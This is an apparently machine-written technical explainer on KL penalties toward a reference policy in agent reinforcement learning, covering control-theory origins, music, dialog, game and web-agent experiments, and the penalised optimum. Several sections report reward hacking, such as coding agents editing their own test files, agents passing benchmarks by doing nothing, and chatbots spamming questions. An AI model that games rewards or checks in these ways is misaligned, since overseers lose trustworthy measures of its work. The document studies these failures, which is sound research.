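# KL Penalties Toward a Reference Policy as a Guard Against Degenerate Agent Actions

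## What is a KL penalty, and which agent actions is it meant to prevent?

A KL penalty is a term in a reinforcement learning objective that lowers a policy's score the further its behaviour departs from that of a reference policy. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of language models use the penalty because training on reward alone can push a model towards outputs that score well but make no sense. The same problem arises when the model is an agent whose outputs are commands that click buttons, fill in forms or run programs.

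In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and training raises the probability of actions that came before a high score, whether or not those actions were sensible.

### A shopping agent and its score

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online store with 1.18 million real products and over 12,000 written instructions, one of which asks for white blackout shades, 66 inches by 66, that are easy to install. On the search page, the agent's action is a text query. On every other page, it picks one of the available buttons. The policy, written π, gives each possible action a probability in a given situation, and a trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one episode. In WebShop, the episode ends when the agent presses Buy, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 only at that point.

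Before any reinforcement learning, Yao and colleagues trained a policy to imitate human shoppers, using about a thousand recorded demonstrations. An imitation policy is the usual choice of reference policy, π_ref, but they did not penalise departures from it. Their results therefore show how training can change a shopping agent without a KL penalty.

The reward is the fraction of the instruction's requirements that the purchased item meets. Each attribute, each option and the price limit counts as one requirement, and a further factor cuts the reward if the item is the wrong type of product. For example, if an instruction has two attributes, two options and a price limit, an item with the right attributes and price but the wrong size and colour earns 3/5, although most shoppers would send it back. A score like this is called a proxy reward because training optimises it in place of what the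 designers want, which it only approximates.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, while the share of tasks it got entirely right fell from 29.1% to 28.7%, a drop of about two tasks in 500 that may be noise. The change in behaviour is clearer. Average trajectory length dropped from 9.4 to 4.8, and the score for choosing the right options fell from 45.2 to 38.9 while the other components rose. On the blackout shades task, the trained agent ran one search (for 65 inches instead of 66), opened one product and bought it, for a reward of 0.2, while a human took eight actions and earned 1.0.

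Partial credit rewards purchases that are hasty but not senseless, and a more serious flaw in the score can reward worse behaviour. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on live websites and used a second model to judge whether it succeeded. When they switched to a weaker judge, the training reward rose, but the agent's success rate in evaluation fell substantially.

### Three kinds of degenerate action

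A degenerate action is one that serves no sensible purpose in the task, and the clearest examples are malformed commands. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on self-hosted sites that included a forum, a shop and a code repository. One variant skipped the usual stage of imitating demonstrations. The model issued commands with missing arguments, and reinforcement learning then made it slightly worse, probably because an agent that almost never finishes a task gets almost no reward to learn from.

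Other degenerate actions are valid but make no progress, either because the agent repeats them or because it does nothing. *RMSWeb* (2026) describes an agent that was researching care insurance in the city of Toyonaka and reached a blocked page of search results. Sending another query the same way left the run stalled, but going directly to the city's official website let it continue. Doing nothing can even earn a reward. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, checks whether the database ends in the correct state, which for some requests is the state it started in. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

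Some valid actions serve only to exploit the score. An agent that dumps all the data into its reply passes 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks, since some of them require only that a short string such as "4" appear in the response. This agent did not learn its trick, so the result shows only that the exploit is rewarded. Agents do find such exploits in training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents edited the test files meant to check their work, at rates between 2.4% and 19.4% before the developers added defences.

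Simple rules catch only some degenerate actions. A parser can recognise a malformed command, and Yang and colleagues give a negative reward to any run that ends in repeated format errors. But a parser can't detect that a well-formed command buys the wrong item. A KL penalty doesn't require a list of bad actions. It discourages the agent from adopting any action that the reference policy would seldom have taken, whatever the reason.

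### Rare actions and senseless actions

That generality has a drawback, because the penalty also discourages sensible actions that the reference policy seldom takes. An action is out-of-distribution when it is rare or absent in the data from which the reference policy learned, and training should discover some of these actions. Wei and colleagues raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 20.6% after imitation to 44.8% after reinforcement learning, and they credit part of the gain to strategies beyond those in the demonstrations. This is a proposed explanation, and they did not count the new strategies, but a policy limited to what the demonstrators did would be unlikely to improve so much.

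Common actions can also be bad. In the simulated store, Yao and colleagues had their agent sample its clicks from the imitation policy's probabilities, because always choosing the most probable click could leave it going uselessly back and forth between two pages.

Using a KL penalty assumes that, for a given reference policy and task, the reference rarely takes most of the senseless actions. This seems likely for malformed commands if the reference learned from clean demonstrations, but less likely for repetition, since people often scroll and retry.

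### The penalised objective

For a single situation with a set of possible actions a, the divergence of the trained policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

In words: for each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, then average these log-ratios using the trained policy's own probabilities as weights. The result is zero when the policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. This quantity is the policy-to-reference KL. Exchanging the two policies gives the reference-to-policy KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which is generally a different number. (Many authors call the first of these "reverse KL", but usage varies.)

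Training with the penalty then maximises

J(π) = E[reward] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[reward] is the average reward under the trained policy and β, the KL coefficient, sets how much reward one nat of departure must bring in to be worthwhile. A large β holds the policy close to the reference. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the base model drops out of the objective altogether. The policy that maximises J has a simple formula, in which each reference probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

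*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) writes this objective for web agents and interprets the KL term as penalizing deviation from a prior, which could come from a language model, human knowledge or a written workflow. It assumes that the reference gives every available action at least some minimum probability. An assumption like this is needed because the log-ratio becomes infinite when the trained policy uses an action to which the reference gives probability zero.

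An agent built on a language model writes each command as a series of tokens, or word fragments, produced one at a time. There are too many possible commands to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes generating text with the trained policy, computing the log-probability of the same tokens under the trained policy and the reference policy, and subtracting one from the other. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual arrangement in training from human feedback, where the reward arrives once at the end of a response while the penalty applies to each token. This arrangement makes the penalty part of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), makes the penalty a separate term in the loss instead.

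### One page, three actions

Suppose the shopping agent is on a checkout page where it can click the confirmation button, scroll, or resubmit a form. The reference policy nearly always clicks the button, but the trained policy has learned to resubmit the form.

| Action | Reference | Trained policy | ln(trained / reference) | Share of policy-to-reference KL | Share of reference-to-policy KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
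| Click | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.22 | 1.98 |
| Scroll | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Resubmit | 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.38 | 3.51 | −0.04 |
| Total, before rounding | | | | 3.30 | 1.92 |

The policy-to-reference KL is about 3.30 nats. The resubmission term alone is larger than this total, while the click term is small and negative because the trained policy clicks less often than the reference. The reference-to-policy KL is about 1.92 nats, nearly all of it from the same drop in clicking.

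The two directions therefore penalise different faults. Policy-to-reference KL is high when the agent often does what the reference rarely does, which describes a degenerate habit well. It penalises omissions only lightly. For a policy that never scrolls and clicks with probability 0.99, it is only about 0.09 nats. The reference-to-policy KL for the same policy is infinite, because the reference scrolls 9% of the time. An agent has to be free to drop its demonstrators' useless habits, which is one reason to prefer policy-to-reference KL as a guard.

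If we add a faulty grader that gives a reward of 1 for a resubmission and 0 for anything else, the reference earns 0.01 on average and the trained policy earns 0.80. With β at 0.5, the penalty on the trained policy is 1.65 and its net score is −0.85, well below the reference's 0.01. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.33 and the net score is 0.47, so the trained policy scores higher. The two policies score equally at a β of about 0.24. A policy that always resubmits has a KL divergence from the reference of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, the largest of any policy in this example. Because the penalty on the degenerate action is finite, a large enough reward can outweigh it.

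The penalty does little to prevent bad actions that the reference policy often takes. By the same arithmetic, always clicking gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.90), about 0.11 nats, whether or not the button leads anywhere.

### How clipping and entropy bonuses differ

Papers on agent training often list the KL penalty next to two other devices that seem to restrain a policy. One is clipping, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced and GRPO inherited. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, collects a batch of experience with the current policy and updates it several times on that batch. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the probability at the time of collection. Once that ratio leaves an interval, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that the reward favours, moving it further no longer improves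 the objective.

Clipping helps with stability. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint. But clipping compares the new policy only with the most recent one, which changes after every batch, and not with the imitation policy that training started from. If each round multiplies the probability of resubmitting the form by 1.2, then 24 rounds take it from 0.01 to just under 0.80, and the ratio for that action never leaves the interval.

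Even within one round, clipping changes the objective without confining the ratios to the interval, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes, and an explicit KL penalty is a separate design choice. *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (2026) proves that with noisy training signals, the expected KL between successive policies, summed over the PPO updates in which the clip is inactive, grows at least in proportion to the number of those updates. The paper notes that PPO need not diverge in practice. Successive steps can also partly cancel, so the sum is not the distance from the starting point. But the result does mean that the clip alone cannot guarantee a fixed bound on the sum.

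Many systems use both clipping and a KL penalty. The objectives in *DeepSeekMath* and Wei et al. each contain a clipped ratio against the recent policy and a KL term. Yang et al. clip but omit the KL term, and Lambert lists several other agent recipes from 2026 that have dropped the penalty toward a reference.

The term "KL penalty" also doesn't specify which policy a system is held close to. Schulman's team also tested a penalty on divergence from the previous policy, which limits the size of each step much as clipping does. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a GRPO baseline from scratch, with no separate reference model, and penalises divergence from the snapshot that generated the data. Removing that penalty made the baseline collapse when rewards were sparse. This is good evidence that the penalty stabilises training, but it isn't evidence about whether an agent stays close to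 human demonstrations.

An entropy bonus differs from the KL penalty more than clipping does. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions, and a bonus for it keeps the agent exploring. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, up to a constant, the bonus equals a KL penalty toward a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the situation. On a page with three buttons, that distribution gives each button a probability of one third, even if pressing it makes no sense. On the checkout page, the reference policy has an entropy of 0.36 nats and the policy that keeps resubmitting has 0.64, so the bonus would favour the worse policy. The shopping agent learned to buy the first plausible item even though its objective included an entropy term throughout.

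## Where did the method come from, and what did the first experiments show?

The KL penalty is older than language models and comes from optimal control theory, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system such as a robot. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (Kim and Kurniawati, 2025) traces it to a series of works that began in 2006 with Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. Todorov wanted a family of control problems that a computer could solve quickly, and he used the penalty to make the algebra tractable rather than to prevent senseless behaviour.

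### Paying to leave the default

Todorov starts from a system that, when uncontrolled, moves at random from state i to state j with probability p_ij. A controller may change these probabilities, but it incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, in addition to an ordinary cost for each state the system visits. For each possible next state, take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities.

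The best new probability of moving to state j is proportional to p_ij · exp(−v(j)), where v(j) is the lowest cost the controller can expect from j onwards. For example, a robot might reach a junction with three exits. By default it takes each exit a third of the time, and the remaining costs beyond them are 1, 2 and 3. The best controller takes the exits with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, for an expected total cost of 1.69. Always taking the lowest-cost exit would raise the total to 2.10, because it adds a divergence of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If the remaining costs were ten times as large, the best controller would take the lowest-cost exit almost every time.

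Todorov tested the method on shortest paths through a grid, with a random walk as the default and a fixed penalty for each step. With a step penalty of 50, the rounded answers matched the true path lengths, which went up to 14. With a step penalty of 1, the influence of the random walk raised the longest to 31. In the modern objective, the coefficient β controls the same trade-off between task performance and staying close to the default.

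Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the cost of a whole trajectory as a KL divergence and called such tasks KL control problems. In their solution, the probability of a trajectory is its default probability multiplied by exp(−total state cost), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. One example is moving a tower of four blocks to another position on a ring, one block at a time. The default moves blocks at random. The solution is equally likely to move the first block left or right, since both routes work equally well and favouring one would add divergence for no benefit.

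Both formulas multiply the default probability, so anything with a default probability of zero stays at zero. Kappen and colleagues use zeros for physically impossible moves, which is harmless. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* applies the same kind of objective to mazes and rules out every move that a default policy never makes. When the default is a learned habit, this can rule out a useful action.

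Todorov's controller sets the probability of the next state directly. In later lecture slides, Todorov (2014) explains that it can impose any dynamics, subject to a penalty. A shopping agent has less control because it only chooses a button, and the website determines which page comes next. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, put the penalty on the choice of action instead. They proved that if the policy must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation, the KL problem is equivalent to an ordinary control problem with an extra penalty of −ln π_ref(action) for each action. Without that restriction, the problem is easier to solve and the solution spreads its probability over several actions.

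Rawlik and colleagues then used each solution as the reference for the next round, and proved that the expected cost never rises between rounds. A moving reference works much like clipping in PPO, whereas a fixed one constrains the policy relative to the same reference throughout. Kim and Kurniawati point out a drawback of fixed references, which is that the solution remains tied to the reference, and it is generally unclear in advance which references lead to a near-optimal policy.

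### A frozen network as the reference

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. The team had trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. It reached 92% accuracy on held-out data, but the melodies it generated wandered and kept repeating the same note. Rules from a composition textbook could supply a reward, but the team considered them an incomplete measure of good music. They wanted the rules to correct the network without erasing what it had learned from real songs.

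Their method begins by copying the trained network. One copy stays frozen and serves as the reference policy, which they call the prior. Reinforcement learning changes the other copies. Choosing a note counts as an action, with 38 to choose from, and the situation is the melody so far. Training maximises

E[r(τ)]/c − KL[q(τ)‖p(τ)]

where τ is a whole melody, r(τ) is its reward under the music rules, q is the policy in training and p is the frozen network. Multiplying the expression by c gives E[r] − c · KL, so c plays the part of β. Here the distinction between penalising states and penalising actions disappears, because the next state is just the old melody with the chosen note added.

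Jaques and colleagues also tested a simpler way to use the frozen network, adding ln p(a|s), the log-probability it gives to the chosen note, to the reward. The full penalty also includes an entropy term, because the negative KL divergence equals the average of ln p plus the entropy of the trained policy. Rewarding ln p alone leaves out the entropy, so the best policy is deterministic.

On the checkout page from the previous section, the reference policy clicks 90% of the time. If the task gives no reward, an agent that maximises ln p will always click, which scores −0.11 on average, while copying the reference would score −0.36. Under the KL penalty, copying the reference incurs no penalty and always clicking incurs one of 0.11 nats. So the log-probability reward favours the reference's most typical action, while the KL penalty favours its whole range of behaviour. The KL penalty is clearly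 preferable for music, since a melody made only of the most likely notes would be dull.

### What the melodies and molecules showed

Jaques and colleagues compared three versions, called Q, Ψ and G. Q adds the log-probability to the reward. Ψ and G both use the full penalty. Ψ builds the frozen network's probabilities into its estimate of each note's value, while G learns a correction and multiplies it by those probabilities when it picks a note. Each version generated 100,000 melodies, with c set to 0.5.

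| Measure | Imitation only | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

The most striking result, the fall in repetition, came from the reward. The frozen network produced the repetition, so staying close to it would have preserved the problem. The music rules subtracted 100 for each excessive repeat. At c = 0.5 that penalty is worth 200 nats, probably far more than any difference in the frozen network's log-probabilities could offset.

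Jaques and colleagues also trained a fourth model on the music rules alone, which shows what the penalty contributed. This model's notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen network. That is a probability of about 0.026, or 1 in 38, the same as if the network had rated all notes equally likely. The fourth model had started as a copy of the frozen network, and by this measure it had lost nearly everything learned from the songs. All three penalised versions kept a higher log-probability, even after three million training steps. G kept the highest but gave up some reward.

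Listeners recruited online then rated which of two melodies they preferred, giving 192 ratings in total. They rated all three versions significantly above the imitation-only network, and Q and Ψ above G. The ratings for Q and Ψ did not differ significantly, so the entropy term made no detectable difference here. However, the team generated Q's melodies by sampling in proportion to its exponentiated value estimates, which restored some of the variety that a deterministic policy would lack, so the comparison doesn't test the theory cleanly. The study shows that the rules and the frozen network together beat imitation, but because listeners didn't judge the model trained on the rules alone, it doesn't show how much worse the music would have sounded without the penalty.

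The second experiment is more troubling for anyone who wants to use the penalty as a guard. The network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the reward combined chemical validity with several measures of suitability as a drug. Two exploits emerged during development. The model could write "N" over and over, or a long run of carbons, "CCCCC…", which scored unrealistically well on one of the measures. Jaques and colleagues added hand-written rules that penalised any string that was shorter than those in the training data or had a longer run of carbons.

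With those rules in place and c at 2.85, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. But a broader measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, and the trained model tended to produce simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Simple strings are more likely to be valid, and the frozen network already gave carbon a high probability, so writing more of it added little divergence. The reward and the reference both pushed the model toward these molecules, so the penalty gave no protection.

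### A chatbot that asked a question every turn

Two years later, some of the same researchers applied the penalty to conversation, the setting closest to training language models from human feedback, where the penalty later became common. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) let people chat online with more than 40 different models and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They then trained new bots on this fixed dataset. The reward combined signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, longer replies and laughter (counted as occurrences of "ha"), with two features of the bot's own text. Bots were rewarded for replies similar in meaning to the user's message and for asking questions, with half a point for a question word and another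 half for a question mark.

Learning from recordings can also lead a bot to prefer words for which it has little data. The basic method, Batch Q, estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring and prefers the word with the highest estimate. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, many estimates rest on little or no data, and some come out much too high by chance. Trying those words would soon expose the errors, but Batch Q can't try anything until training is over, so it drifts towards them. A penalty for departing from a pretrained language model should help with this as well as with flaws in the reward, because it keeps the bot to word choices that are likely to occur in the recordings.

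Without the penalty, the bot exploited the reward by asking a question every turn and filling every reply to the 30-token limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The bots trained with the penalty (c = 2) wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite.

The team recruited 90 online workers to rate the bots. The workers gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the highest possible total is 35.

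| Model | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Q | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| Batch Q with cautious value estimates | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| Batch-constrained Q | 1.87 | 10.58 |
| KL control, Q | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| KL control, Ψ | 3.73 | 14.67 |
| KL control, Ψ, with an averaged prior | 3.47 | 14.44 |

As a group, the penalised models scored significantly higher than the others. Each total has a margin of error of 1.5 to 2 points, so the ranking among the three penalised models means little. All six totals are low for a scale that runs to 35.

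The batch-constrained Q bot also used the pretrained model, but only as a filter. It drew candidate words from the model and chose the one with the highest estimated reward. It got the lowest total of all. Jaques and colleagues explain that the network producing the estimates had itself drifted away from realistic language, so its estimates for ordinary words had become unreliable. On this account, limiting the options when the bot chooses a word is not enough, and the reference also has to shape the learning.

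The team also trained penalised bots on one reward at a time. The crude question reward, which Batch Q had exploited, did little harm when the penalty kept the bot close to ordinary language. The bot trained on that reward alone reached a total of 14.71 and the highest fluency score in the study, 4.31.

In a footnote, the 2019 paper also compares the trained bots with the prior, the pretrained model that had received no reinforcement learning. The trained bots drew more positive reactions from users but did not get better quality ratings, which limits what the experiments prove. Jaques and colleagues think the rewards failed to capture everything that makes a conversation good. Judging by the ratings, the penalty prevented reinforcement learning from spoiling the chatbot, but the reinforcement learning brought no improvement that the raters noticed.

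### Game-playing agents and forgotten skills

Around the same time, developers of game-playing agents were adding a similar term for a different reason. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe one such agent, AlphaStar, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The game offers roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step. AlphaStar first learned to imitate strong human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning and a continual penalty for departing from the imitation policy.

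A reward for winning is harder to cheat than a reward for question marks. Vinyals and colleagues were worried about exploration instead. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. Building aircraft would at first make it lose more often, because it doesn't yet use them well, and random experimentation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that a good air strategy requires. Human players already use such strategies, and the penalty keeps these strategies in the agent's repertoire until it has learned to win with them.

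The team measured the effect by adding the uses of human data one at a time, in a simplified setup with one map and one match-up. The scores are Elo ratings, where a higher number means stronger play.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1400 |
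| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1540 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty scored only 84 points more than imitation alone, and adding the penalty raised the score by another 380. The agent evidently gained far more when the penalty kept it near a good policy during training than when it only started from one.

Human data may also have restrained AlphaStar's behaviour. Its interface allowed a few things that people can't do, such as selecting any set of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent didn't seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the human prior. They cite the opinion of a professional player who was also a co-author, and they did not test whether the agent would have used the abilities without the penalty. The human prior also includes the imitation stage and the rewards for following human strategies, so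 this is weak evidence at best that the penalty restrained the agent.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found an even larger effect in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things from them. Their agent used a mouse and keyboard, so it resembles a web agent more than AlphaStar does. They first trained it to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent had 10 minutes to make the pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20.

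The long chain of items makes forgetting a serious problem. The agent can't earn a reward for smelting iron until it has chopped wood, made tools, mined ore and built a furnace. While training concentrates on the early steps, the reward doesn't reinforce the later skills, and updates that improve wood-chopping can erase them. Baker and colleagues therefore added a KL term between the agent's policy and a frozen copy of the pretrained policy.

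With the KL term, and after extra imitation training on videos of the early game, the agent reached a reward of about 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. People given the same goal made one in 12%. Without the KL term, progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think the agent had lost skills such as making a wooden pickaxe before it could earn any reward for them. They infer this from where progress stopped, though it fits the pattern well.

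Neither paper's main text specifies the direction of the KL divergence. The direction matters for forgetting because the policy-to-reference KL penalizes the policy only slightly for dropping a rare skill.

In both games the penalty improved performance, although nobody reported a flaw in the reward. So when a penalised agent outperforms an unpenalised one in later experiments, the penalty may have prevented exploitation of the reward, or it may have preserved useful skills. The dialogue study gives direct evidence of prevention, because the researchers could read the nonsense that the unpenalised bot produced.

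The Minecraft agent also shows the limits of preserving existing skills. When Baker and colleagues skipped the extra imitation and started from the general video policy, the agent reached a reward of only about 13. It learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but never to smelt an iron ingot, even with the KL term. The researchers suspect the frozen policy was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had all the materials.

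## What does the penalty guarantee about the trained policy?

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and its formula shows what the penalty rules out, what it only discourages, and how quickly that effect weakens as β falls.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single situation with a reward r(a) for each action, the policy has to maximise

Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

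while its probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so every action must offer the same gain for each bit of probability added to it. That gain is the derivative of the expression with respect to π(a):

r(a) − β · (ln[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + 1)

Setting this equal to a constant and rearranging gives ln π(a) = ln π_ref(a) + r(a)/β + another constant. Taking exponentials of both sides then gives the optimum:

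π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same derivation. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, add that the objective has only one maximum, so no other policy scores as high. The formula has the same form as Todorov's controller, with reward in place of cost.

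On the checkout page from the first section, the reference resubmits the form 1% of the time, and the faulty grader gives a reward of 1 only for resubmitting. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of resubmitting by e², or about 7.4, and the best policy resubmits 7% of the time. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best policy resubmits 99.6% of the time. The best policy resubmits half the time when β is about 0.22, because the multiplier is then 99, which cancels the reference's odds of 99 to 1 against resubmitting.

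### Reading the formula as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as a Bayesian update. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probabilities assigned to each possibility before seeing some evidence. It multiplies each one by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales so they sum to 1. In the formula, the reference policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

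The match is exact if exp(r) is a probability. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the optimum, because Z cancels it, so rewards can always be shifted to zero or below, which keeps exp(r) from exceeding 1. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, the optimum is then the reference's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

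A smaller β counts the same evidence more than once. With β at 0.1, the factor is exp(r) raised to the tenth power, which is the update Bayes' rule would give if ten independent graders all gave the same verdict. But there is only one grader, so the formula weights any flaw in its verdict as if ten independent graders had shared it.

This reading also explains why a good reward isn't enough. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on a few that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model had explored every possible output. A model that writes the same excellent sentence every time is still a poor language model. (For a web agent this matters less, since one reliable way to book a flight may be all that anyone wants.)

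Korbak and colleagues also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework, since other methods reach similar targets without it. Their argument treats a whole text as one choice. An agent on a website also has to deal with pages that it doesn't control, which makes reinforcement learning harder to replace. They concede that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β. Here, the Bayesian view is mainly useful for separating two kinds of failure. The target policy may be bad because the reward or reference is flawed, or training may not reach the target policy.

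### Actions the reference never takes

The formula strictly guarantees only that an action with probability zero under the reference also has probability zero under the optimum, as in the earlier control problems. In WebShop, for example, the optimal policy never chooses a button that isn't on the page.

Agents that write their commands as text have no such guarantee. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small, so it gives some probability to every string it could write. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* assumes this. The penalty therefore discourages strange commands but doesn't forbid them. For example, if a command has 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of about 138 nats from the reference. If the command raises the reward from 0 to 1, writing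 it is worthwhile only when β is below 1/138, or about 0.007. In practice the divergence is often smaller, because the rest of a command tends to become likely once the model has written the first few words.

Developers who need a true prohibition can build it into the target distribution. Korbak and colleagues describe multiplying the reference probability by 0 for forbidden outputs and by 1 for all others, then rescaling. Forbidden outputs then have zero probability in the target, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

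A reference policy that assigns almost no probability to some actions also causes problems. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies agents with continuous actions, where the reference is a bell curve around the expected action. In situations far from the demonstrations, the curve can become extremely narrow. Almost any action other than the expected one then receives an enormous penalty, which makes the calculation unstable. Setting a minimum width keeps the penalty from becoming infinite, but the paper finds that this isn't enough for the agent to learn effectively.

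### Tasks that an agent passes or fails

Many web tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The formula then gives every successful route the same multiplier, exp(1/β), so the optimal policy's odds of success are the reference's odds times exp(1/β).

If the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time, its odds of success are 1 to 4. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy's odds are 0.25 × 22,026, or about 5,500 to 1, so it succeeds 99.98% of the time.

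| β | Success rate of the optimum | Policy-to-reference KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

The divergence levels off because a policy can succeed every time by behaving as the reference does when the reference succeeds. This policy's divergence from the reference is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that the optimum approaches this policy as β shrinks, and that no other policy that always succeeds is closer to the reference.

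The same β can lead to very different success rates with different references. The paper calculates that, for a 90% success rate, β should be 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. It suggests choosing the target success rate first and calculating β from that.

Every successful route gets the same multiplier, so each keeps the share of successes it had under the reference. For example, suppose a customer-service agent should refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. The reference checks the rules and explains the refusal in 19% of attempts and does nothing in 1%, which also passes, so doing nothing makes up 5% of its successes. Under the optimum at β = 0.1, that share is still 5%, but almost every attempt now succeeds, so the agent does nothing in 5% of all attempts instead of 1%.

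So the odd route became five times as common, which is the most it could have grown. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy multiplies any route's probability by at most one over the reference's success rate. This guarantee is strong when the reference already does reasonably well, but much weaker on hard tasks. If the reference succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a route can become up to a thousand times as common. And if most of those rare successes exploit a flaw in the grader, so will most of the trained agent's successes. The checkout page is the extreme case, since the only rewarded action there is the senseless one.

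GRPO changes the size of the multiplier. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When 20% of attempts pass, the standard deviation is 0.4, so the gap between a pass and a fail grows from 1 to 2.5. With β at 0.1, the multiplier for success relative to failure is then e²⁵ instead of e¹⁰. A value of β from a GRPO system therefore can't be compared directly with one from a system that uses raw rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives the optimum for a single GRPO update. All passing outputs share one factor and all failing outputs share another, so the successful routes still keep their probabilities relative to each other.

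### When the odd route scores higher

That protection depends on the grader treating all successes alike. Partial credit breaks it. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, write out how the optimum changes the ratio between two outputs. In terms of an odd route and an ordinary one, it is

π*(odd) / π*(ordinary) = [π_ref(odd) / π_ref(ordinary)] · exp([r(odd) − r(ordinary)] / β)

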